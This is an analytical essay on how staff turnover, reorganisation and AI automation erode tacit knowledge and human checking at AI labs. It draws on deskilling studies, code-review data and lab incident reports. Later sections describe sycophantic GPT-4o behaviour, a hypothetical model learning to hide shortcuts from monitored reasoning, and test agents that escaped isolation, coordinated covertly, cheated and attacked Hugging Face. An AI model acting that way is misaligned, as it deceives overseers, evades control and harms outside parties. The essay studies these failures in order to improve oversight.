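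The leadership of safety systems has changed less often. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. He was responsible for model alignment, the rules used to reward models in training, and evaluations of dangerous abilities. When he left, OpenAI lost someone who had been there since before ChatGPT existed, but Saachi Jain immediately took over as interim head.

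Weng reportedly returned to OpenAI less than three weeks after the news of Heidecke's departure, to lead research on AI systems that improve themselves. Two days before her return, according to 新智元, she had left the start-up she co-founded. She knows how OpenAI tested its models in 2024, which could be useful to Jain. But she may have an outdated idea of who does what, as anyone might after returning to a team that changed while they were away.

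### Is safety work better inside research?

In the July reorganisation, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research leader. OpenAI argues that safety work belongs inside model development.

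There is a good argument for having safety staff work beside researchers. Many decisions that affect a model's safety come early, when researchers choose its training data and decide what behaviour to reward. A separate safety team might see the model only after those choices have become hard to reverse. Staff who work beside the researchers can ask why a training run behaved oddly, and can learn things that nobody would think to put in a report. A safety team that receives only finished test results has to rely on records, like the Boeing inspector who checked the signatures but not the plane.

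A merger can therefore increase team familiarity between safety specialists and researchers. If five safety specialists each join a different research group of nine, they lose the ten working pairs they had with one another but gain 45 with researchers. Whether this helps depends on the work. Someone checking how a model learned to deceive its graders needs the researchers, while someone comparing a model's dangerous abilities with those of earlier models may rely more on other safety specialists.

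The main objection is that safety teams may lose their independence. When one executive is responsible for both research progress and safety, that person settles disputes between the two and has reasons to want the model finished. Working side by side does not solve this, since airline co-pilots sit next to their captains and still find it hard to challenge them. Safety researchers' independence would depend less on whom they report to if they had the right to stop a release, as sailors on an aircraft carrier have the right to halt flights.

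The dispute about Preparedness is harder to judge, partly because the two accounts overlap. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the Financial Times report that OpenAI shut the team down at the end of July and gave its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The company reportedly described this as streamlining before a stock market listing, and nobody seems to have lost their job.

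OpenAI replied on 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. By then the company was calling her its head of safety, without the word "interim". The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin acknowledges that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

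Both sides agree that different leaders handle different risks, but they disagree about whether the result is still a team. Tacit knowledge depends less on whether it is called a team than on whether the same people keep working together, which is not clear from either account. If a team of 12 splits into three groups of four that no longer work with each other, only 18 of its 66 pairs (27%) still work together. If the 12 still meet every week under Jain to compare results, they should keep most of their familiarity with one another.

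In the original article, Constantin raises a separate worry, that no single team now has the whole picture. Some risks span several subjects. A model that is slightly better at both hacking and improving itself might look acceptable to each specialist, even though the combination is more dangerous. But all three leaders report to the same person, so somebody is responsible for combining their assessments. The report was more alarming because it came weeks after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The reported break-up happened after that incident, so it cannot have caused it.

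### David Robinson's resignation

In October 2026, David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. He said that three and a half years at the company had made him one of its longest-serving employees.

Growth alone could make Robinson's remark true. He would have joined in about April 2023, when OpenAI had between 375 and 770 employees, or about 450 if it grew steadily that year. If OpenAI now has, say, 5,000 employees, at most about 9% of them could have been there longer than he had, even if none of the original 450 had left. At Anthropic, someone with the same length of service would be among the first 300 employees, which would put them in the longest-serving 6% of staff in September 2026. His remark is therefore good evidence that long experience is scarce at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that people leave OpenAI unusually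 quickly.

The departing staffer wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought no longer suitable for more capable AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but said OpenAI was not careful enough "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". He pointed to its failure to stop its AI from misbehaving during tests.

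Robinson proposed that AI companies learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. If he is right, a lab should hire more people who have spent years running dangerous operations elsewhere. These hires would raise the share of newcomers but could still make the lab safer.

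The comparison is limited because a nuclear plant runs the same reactor for decades, so its staff can refine their procedures and practise them on a simulator that matches it, whereas an AI lab's models keep changing. The habits of planning slowly and expecting mistakes would transfer more easily than the procedures, but a company racing its competitors finds slow planning hardest to accept.

Robinson saw the work at first hand for longer than most of his colleagues, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. His complaint, at least as Constantin reports it, is also about speed rather than lost knowledge. Rushing could lead to lost knowledge if it leaves people no time to teach, but even a lab whose staff had worked together for ten years could rush.

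A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The spokesperson did not directly address the point about experience, but better monitoring and outside testing would help to catch mistakes whatever their cause. In the same week, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. This shows that the tests could still stop a release two months after the disputed reorganisation, which is reassuring about problems they can detect.

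OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors have a secure place to work on site and hold discussions with employees, which could give them knowledge that the lab's documents leave out. They may also prompt staff to question old habits, as the guests did in Arrow and McGrath's groups. But they need somebody inside to tell them where to look, so they work better as a complement to experienced staff than as a replacement.

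### Departures and reorganisations at other labs

Other labs have made similar changes, but OpenAI's are unusually well documented, partly because its former employees have written about them. In April 2023 Google merged its research groups Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, a far larger reorganisation than any in OpenAI's safety teams. Later that year Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members into the group that builds generative AI. Meta gave much the same reason as OpenAI did in 2026, that the work should be closer to the products.

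Safety researchers leave other labs too. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers responsible for safeguards publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within one week in February 2026. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, had led Anthropic's safeguards research team. By October, leading researchers at both companies were openly pressing their employers to change, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). This open dissent is in some ways a good sign, because these researchers have not yet left and taken their knowledge with them.

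Some of that knowledge remains useful for safety after the person who holds it leaves the lab. Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, went on to found AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies. An auditor who has worked inside a lab knows which questions tend to go unanswered in test reports. Such an auditor can judge what the lab publishes on the public's behalf, though former colleagues can no longer consult them every day.

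Press reports of resignations can't provide an exit rate or show whether one lab keeps its staff better than another. A company with 5,300 employees and a modest exit rate of 10% a year loses about ten people a week, and almost none of them make the news. Those who do are mostly senior or have a grievance. Press reports can still identify particular people whose absence might matter, as the absence of Boeing's door-plug expert did.

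## What happens to human checking when AI takes it over

Even people who stay at a lab can lose the ability to do a task unaided after a machine takes over part of it. Researchers call this deskilling. It matters for safety if people still have to catch the machine's mistakes, because they may need the skill they have stopped using.

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator may handle the controls like a beginner. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. An operator who has only been watching also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their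 shift to form that picture.

People also can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, since the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

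An engineer who reviews AI-written code has one advantage over a plant operator, because the code doesn't change while the engineer reads it. But the gradual loss of skill could be just as serious. Bainbridge warned that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A company might therefore not notice the loss for years. Most of Anthropic's staff have joined since 2024, so few of them can have learned the company's systems before AI wrote much of the code.

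### Colonoscopists working without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then chose at random which colonoscopies to do with it.

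*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study that looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, before and after AI was introduced. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

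Random assignment made the later patients examined without AI similar to those examined with it, but not to the earlier patients. A different season or mix of patients could therefore explain some of the fall. HMP Global Learning Network reports that patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, so even a slightly younger group would lower the rate. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after AI arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

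A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
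|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after they stopped using AI than before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a modest loss. The less experienced doctors had gained well over a year of extra practice by the final phase, which could have hidden some deskilling.

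The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people work unaided again. The Norwegian veterans also gained nothing from AI, so they may never have relied on it. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study reassuring, although the doctors may simply have improved with time.

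An AI lab is more like the Polish centres, because its engineers use AI every day and have to spot its mistakes in the same week. Even if their attention slips only while they are using AI, that still matters because they need that attention to catch its mistakes.

### Pilots who can fly but lose track of the flight

Different skills may also fade at different speeds. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The researchers turned off the autopilot, then also the flight director, which shows the pilot what control movements to make. In separate tests, pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, and notice faulty instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings.

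Most pilots could still fly by hand, although only two of the 16 ever practised with both aids off. They almost never strayed off course while arriving at the airport. They did worse at tasks that required thinking, including keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. None practised navigating by beacons alone. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. Casner told Inside Science that without the computer, pilots have to build a mental picture of the flight and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

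About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With full automation, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without either aid. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on also tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. The researchers concluded that pilots might keep these skills if they actively followed what the automation was doing.

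The study did not test the pilots before they began using automation, or compare them with pilots who had never used it. Navigating by beacons may just be harder than holding a course. But a 1971 experiment that the researchers cite tested pilots before and after four months without flying, and found the same pattern of hand-eye skills lasting while thinking skills declined.

This suggests that engineers at an AI lab who rarely write code will probably still be able to write some. They seem more likely to lose their knowledge of how the parts of a large system affect one another and which results should look strange. Safety testing depends most on that knowledge.

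### Learning a new tool with AI help

The doctors and pilots had learned their skills before machines took over part of the work, but many people at a growing lab are still learning theirs. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used, and then took a quiz without AI.

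The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (given as 17% in the paper because of different rounding). It was not significantly faster either, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes talking to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors. People working without AI had run into a median of three errors, which they had to solve alone, compared with one in the AI group.

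Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", but more than half had coded for at least seven years, and the group without AI did better at every level of experience. An expert recruited from a rival lab might therefore also learn the new lab's systems less well if they rely on AI.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| How participants used the AI | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time |
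|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

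These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who were struggling may have relied on the AI more. Random assignment supports only the overall difference. The experiment also lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant that responded only when asked. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do the whole task to impair learning more, but they did not test this, or whether the gap would close after a few months on a real job, where people have more reason to learn.

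In an earlier trial run, about 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after a stricter warning. If a lab asks its engineers to practise without AI, many may not comply.

### Asking Claude instead of a colleague

Engineers at Anthropic have noticed some of these effects. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried that their skills were fading, including those they needed to supervise Claude, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision". One explained that debugging a hard problem by hand involves reading a lot that doesn't help solve it, but "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works". Others were not concerned, and one said that the skills would come back if they were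 needed, which is roughly what the Norwegian trial found for colonoscopy.

Experience still helped people catch bad suggestions. A security engineer described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way", like an idea from a talented junior colleague. Only someone with experience would have recognised the problem.

The survey also suggests a loss that tests of individual skill would miss. Many employees had begun taking their questions to Claude first. One estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude, and a senior engineer was sad that junior people came with questions less often. A newcomer who asks a colleague about a test gets an answer and also learns who understands that test, while the colleague learns what newcomers find confusing. These exchanges help build transactive memory, whereas an answer from Claude may provide only the information.

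Suppose that a newcomer has 30 colleagues with different expertise and asks ten questions a week, each equally likely to suit any of them. After n questions, the newcomer has consulted an average of

30 × (1 − (29/30)ⁿ)

different colleagues. If every question goes to a person, that is about 22 colleagues after four weeks. If 85% of the questions go to AI, it is between five and six, and the newcomer needs about six months to reach 22. In a lab where many people arrive each month and teams often change, the newcomer may never catch up.

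This assumes that AI never mentions a colleague. A lab could have its assistant add to each answer the name of the person who knows most about the subject, much as Moreland and Myaskovsky gave their groups information about one another's skills. AI may also give experts more time for difficult questions by answering routine ones. One employee said that Claude had cut dependence on the team by 80%, but that the remaining 20% was crucial. The senior engineer who missed being asked questions thought that junior colleagues now got better answers and learned faster.

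About half of the people interviewed said they worked with colleagues as much as before. The survey's proportions are unreliable because it was not anonymous and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to respond. It is also more than a year old, and the models have improved since. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked when each person had joined the company, but the published results do not compare newcomers with veterans. That comparison would show whether newcomers, who have the most to learn about their colleagues, consult them least.

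### Who reviews the code when AI writes it

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and the company's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures come from Anthropic's securities filing, as reported by the news site Infobae in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

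An engineer who spent four hours a week reviewing code in 2024 would need 180 hours a week to read 45 times as much at the same pace, and a week has only 168. Some of the extra code is probably routine, and code is easier to read when AI can explain it, but people still can't be reading all of it as carefully as they used to.

These figures don't show who approves the code. In the 2025 survey, more than half of the staff said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to Claude. They tended to check its work closely when mistakes would have serious consequences, and they kept for themselves high-level design and decisions that required "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. But these were personal habits, and many people said the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept was moving. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude took without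 human input rose from about 10 to 21.

The best detailed evidence on what happens to review comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. The company met the goal ten months later, by which time AI had written about 90% of the changes.

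| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Combined with the percentages, this means that reviewers commented on roughly two thirds more changes than before, so they were not doing less work. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved twice as many without commenting.

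Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging an AI-written change than to open a new feature. This is evidence for automated review. However, He and colleagues point out that their measures would miss many defects and incidents, and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. The measures would probably also miss most faulty safety tests.

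Code review also spreads knowledge, because reviewers learn how other people's code works. They probably learn less when they approve changes without comment. If fewer people understand each part of the code, a resignation or reorganisation could do more damage, even if AI review catches just as many bugs.

A lab can concentrate its reviewers' time on safety-critical changes. If its engineers have time to read only one line in 45 as carefully as before, they could still read every change to the safety tests, monitoring and access controls, provided these make up no more than about 2% of the code. The lab would also need to prevent AI from deciding by itself which changes count as safety-critical.

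### The case for AI reviewers

An AI reviewer remains available when staff resign, go on holiday or move to another team. It can apply the same checks to every change and search years of records before commenting on each one. At Boeing, a program that compared the message log with the removal records might have detected that the door plug's record was missing, even while the factory's expert was on holiday.

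AI can also help turn unwritten practice into tests. When an experienced engineer explains why a result looks wrong, an AI agent can write a check for the same problem within minutes and run it on every later model. This suits problems like Hugging Face's shuffling bug. An engineer would still have to decide when a result is strange enough to stop a training run, but the AI could collect similar past cases.

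AI review already gives good results in science. At STOC and ICML, two computer science conferences, authors tried a Google tool that reviewed their papers. According to *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), 35.4% of those with theory papers found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These authors presumably knew their work well, so the tool caught gaps that experts had missed.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents to a survey about another conference rated AI reviews as more thorough than human ones, and that their ratings of AI reviews varied less. Yet 49.4% thought the AI had missed points that a person would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. Consistency helps when the check is good, but a consistent reviewer with a gap in its knowledge will miss the same problem every time.

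AI reviewers also turn over. When a lab switches to a new model, it replaces all of its AI reviewers on the same day, and the new ones may miss different faults. The lab can manage this more easily than a wave of resignations, because it can first test the new model on hundreds of old changes with known faults. But someone has to keep that collection up to date and judge whether it matters if the new model misses faults that the old one caught.

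Some knowledge is also missing from the records that AI can search. One Anthropic engineer said Claude lacked "a lot of intrinsic information" about how the team's code worked, and that doing the job themselves was often quicker than explaining it to Claude.

### Do AI reviewers share the author's blind spots?

A second reviewer adds most when they make different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss a fraction m of errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the fraction that gets past both is

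m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 1% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second reviewer catches less than half of what the first one missed. The same problem arises when an AI reviews code written by the same model. If the model made a mistake because it misunderstood what a test was supposed to measure, a second copy may misunderstand it too.

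Evidence from scientific peer review suggests that AI reviewers repeat each other's criticisms more often than human reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI therefore preserved almost all of the variety in criticisms, but replacing all of them would not. Three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46.3% of the human reviewers' specific criticisms.

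This evidence is indirect. Two reviewers who raise the same valid point don't necessarily miss the same problems. Most of the AI criticisms did not overlap, so a second AI reviewer still added something. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, so removing AI from the process would also lose many valid criticisms. Reviewing papers also differs from reviewing code, because a code reviewer can run the program to see whether it works.

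A lab could reduce the overlap by using a model from another company, or by telling the reviewer what a test is for but not how the author says it works. Tests that run the code are better still, because they can fail even when both models rate the code as correct, unless the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests. The evidence best supports pairing one AI reviewer with one person who knows the system, which brings back the problem of maintaining that person's skills.

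### Keeping people able to check

Better AI makes this problem harder. Suppose an AI reviewer lets one serious mistake through in every 1,000 changes, and an engineer then reads 20 changes a week. The engineer will see a serious mistake about once a year. If the AI becomes ten times as good, that falls to once a decade. The engineer's check will still be worth having if it works, but the engineer will have almost no chance to practise it and no quick way to find out if it has stopped working. Bainbridge expected this, and thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training people.

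She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Some Anthropic engineers already solve problems without Claude now and then to stay sharp. Many of Shen and Tamkin's participants used AI against instructions, so a lab would do better to schedule such practice than to leave it to individuals. Practice is also less risky in a lab than in a power plant, because an engineer can work through an old training failure on a copy of the records.

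Planting faults would give reviewers more practice. Bainbridge warned against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. A lab can avoid this by planting known mistakes in a separate set of practice changes. It can then tell reviewers which ones they missed. If one change in 20 contained a mistake, an engineer who read 20 practice changes a month would see 12 mistakes a year instead of one. The lab would also learn what share of mistakes its engineers still catch, and could compare newcomers with veterans, and people who use AI heavily with those who don't.

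Bainbridge also argued that if people must check a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. For an AI lab, that could mean having agents make smaller changes to safety tests and give a reason for each one. A lab that has just increased its output 45-fold may be reluctant to slow down in this way. Applying the rule only to the small part of the code that determines whether a model is safe to release would keep the slowdown small.

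## Published errors at AI labs and whether lost knowledge caused them

AI labs sometimes publish accounts of their own mistakes. These are the nearest thing to direct evidence of whether missing know-how has caused errors inside a lab. For each mistake, the knowledge that could have prevented it was in one of four situations:

- **It had left.** The people who had it had resigned or moved to other work.
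- **It was in the building but did not reach the decision.** Somebody knew, but the people deciding did not.
- **Somebody voiced it and lost the argument.** The people deciding heard the warning and went ahead.
- **Nobody had it.** Keeping every employee would not have helped.

Only the first is strictly a loss of knowledge. But growth and reorganisation could also contribute to the second, by leaving people unsure whom to tell, and to the third, if colleagues who barely know each other take each other's doubts less seriously. A single mistake can involve more than one of the four.

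### Testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and gave the new version to a small number of users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to it, which the company calls "vibe checks". These testers know OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, but they also rely on "judgment and taste". Some of them felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated tests looked good and the trial users liked it.

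OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The main failure here was that OpenAI overruled a warning. The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the testers (Willison, 2025). But nobody flagged flattery during the hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance on its models, but their work was not yet part of the checks before a release. Apparently nobody foresaw that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, would together weaken the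 part of training that had kept flattery in check.

The testers had what Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which they could not put into words, and a vague feeling is hard to defend when the metrics are good. According to the newsletter Interconnects, odd models are common during development, and it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one. A lab that held back a model whenever a tester felt uneasy might therefore release very little.

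Whether a lab should delay a release because its testers feel uneasy depends on how good the testers are. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that experienced testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 31% chance of being faulty. If less practised testers feel uneasy about 50% of faulty updates and 40% of sound ones, the chance is only 12%, barely above the 10% rate for all updates. Managers would have good reason to delay a release when the experienced testers are uneasy, but little reason when the less practised ones are. Fast growth could therefore weaken this check even if no tester leaves, by adding testers whose unease is a less reliable sign of a fault. A lab could measure these rates for its own testers by recording their doubts before each release and comparing them with what happened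 afterwards.

OpenAI does not name staff tenure, handovers or reorganisation as a cause. The update came within a year of the company dissolving its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, but those teams' work had little to do with this kind of testing. The experienced people were still there, and their instincts about the update were right.

OpenAI's remedies included adding tests for flattery and giving more weight to hands-on testing. OpenAI also committed to blocking a release over a behaviour problem, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. Under that commitment, it would rely more on testers' tacit knowledge instead of replacing it.

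### A hypothetical penalty in the wrong place

Researchers often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because that reasoning may reveal that the model is cheating on a task. If training penalizes the model for what it writes there, it may learn to leave cheating out of its written reasoning instead of learning not to cheat.

Suppose a lab penalises a model for taking shortcuts during training, and someone accidentally applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model might then discuss fewer shortcuts but take more without mentioning them.

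Researchers at the lab may know that nobody should penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, but in this example the settings for the run did not reflect that knowledge. The mistake looks the same whether a newcomer didn't know the rule or a veteran connected the penalty to the wrong text.

This knowledge is easy to write down, and an automatic check could block a training run if a penalty depends on the model's reasoning. Catching the mistake afterwards is harder to codify, because a fall in visible shortcuts looks like good news and someone has to wonder whether it is too good.

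### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. According to an incident notice quoted by Willison (2025), one affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became more widespread from 29 August. Another lasted from 26 August to 5 September.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating only when the complaints became more frequent and persistent late in the month. Its own tests had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the bugs caused different symptoms on each.

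Of the errors in these accounts, one bug most resembles a case of forgotten know-how. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a fault that sometimes made the model skip its most likely next word. In August 2025, they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the software that prepares Claude's code to run on Google's chips.

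Anthropic was growing so fast that, on the estimate used earlier, at most about half of its staff in September 2025 had been there when engineers added the workaround in December. Someone who remembered that work might have insisted on more tests before the workaround was removed. But nobody seems to have known about the deeper bug in December either, so the engineers who added the workaround could easily have decided to remove it too. Anthropic does not say who wrote or removed the workaround, or name tenure, handovers or reorganisation as a cause.

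Anthropic fixed the bugs and said it would develop more sensitive tests, run them continuously on the systems customers use, and build better tools for investigating complaints. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company closed the case on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared. These bugs affected quality, not safety, but no customers would have reported a similar bug in a safety test.

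### Early warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and were supposed to be cut off from the internet and each other. They got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents shared a message board they had improvised inside a service for installing software, and that about 700 joined the attack.

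People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

1. **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.
2. **27 June:** A security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
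3. **5 July:** The agents' heavy use had crashed the service the night before. Staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, fixed the weakness they had found and rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board.
4. **7 July:** The hacking tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
5. **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
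6. **19 and 20 July:** Another alarm led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents with the attack that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

The first sighting came more than six weeks before the break-in, and the June alarm two weeks before. Yet OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication among the agents mattered. They treated the incident as a broken and compromised service, which they repaired.

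So OpenAI staff had the knowledge, but it did not inform the decision to restart the tests. OpenAI has not explained why, but it says that behaviour like this may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take expertise from several teams, including those working on alignment, security and the later stages of training. That describes a problem of transactive memory. For example, a security engineer who finds agents leaving notes for each other needs to know that an alignment researcher would be alarmed, and which researcher to contact.

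Growth and reorganisation could make this kind of failure more likely, but OpenAI does not name either as a cause, or mention staff tenure or handovers. The disputed break-up of its Preparedness team came after the attack. Even staff who had worked together for years could have missed the significance of the notes, because OpenAI knows of no earlier case of AI agents mounting an unauthorised attack together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. This suggests an industry-wide blind spot more than a staffing problem at one company, although all three had been hiring quickly or reorganising.

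Some of the missing knowledge was in OpenAI's test results. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Some were impossible, which gave persistent agents a reason to cheat. The records of these failures were useful only if somebody thought to ask whether the tasks were broken, as somebody who knew the test well might have done.

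OpenAI already had a written response plan for AI safety incidents, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, set out how it would manage severe risks. But the framework applied mainly to released models and only in some cases to those used internally, and an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI also had software that monitored its models' reasoning during many training runs, but did not use it during these tests. The company calculates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

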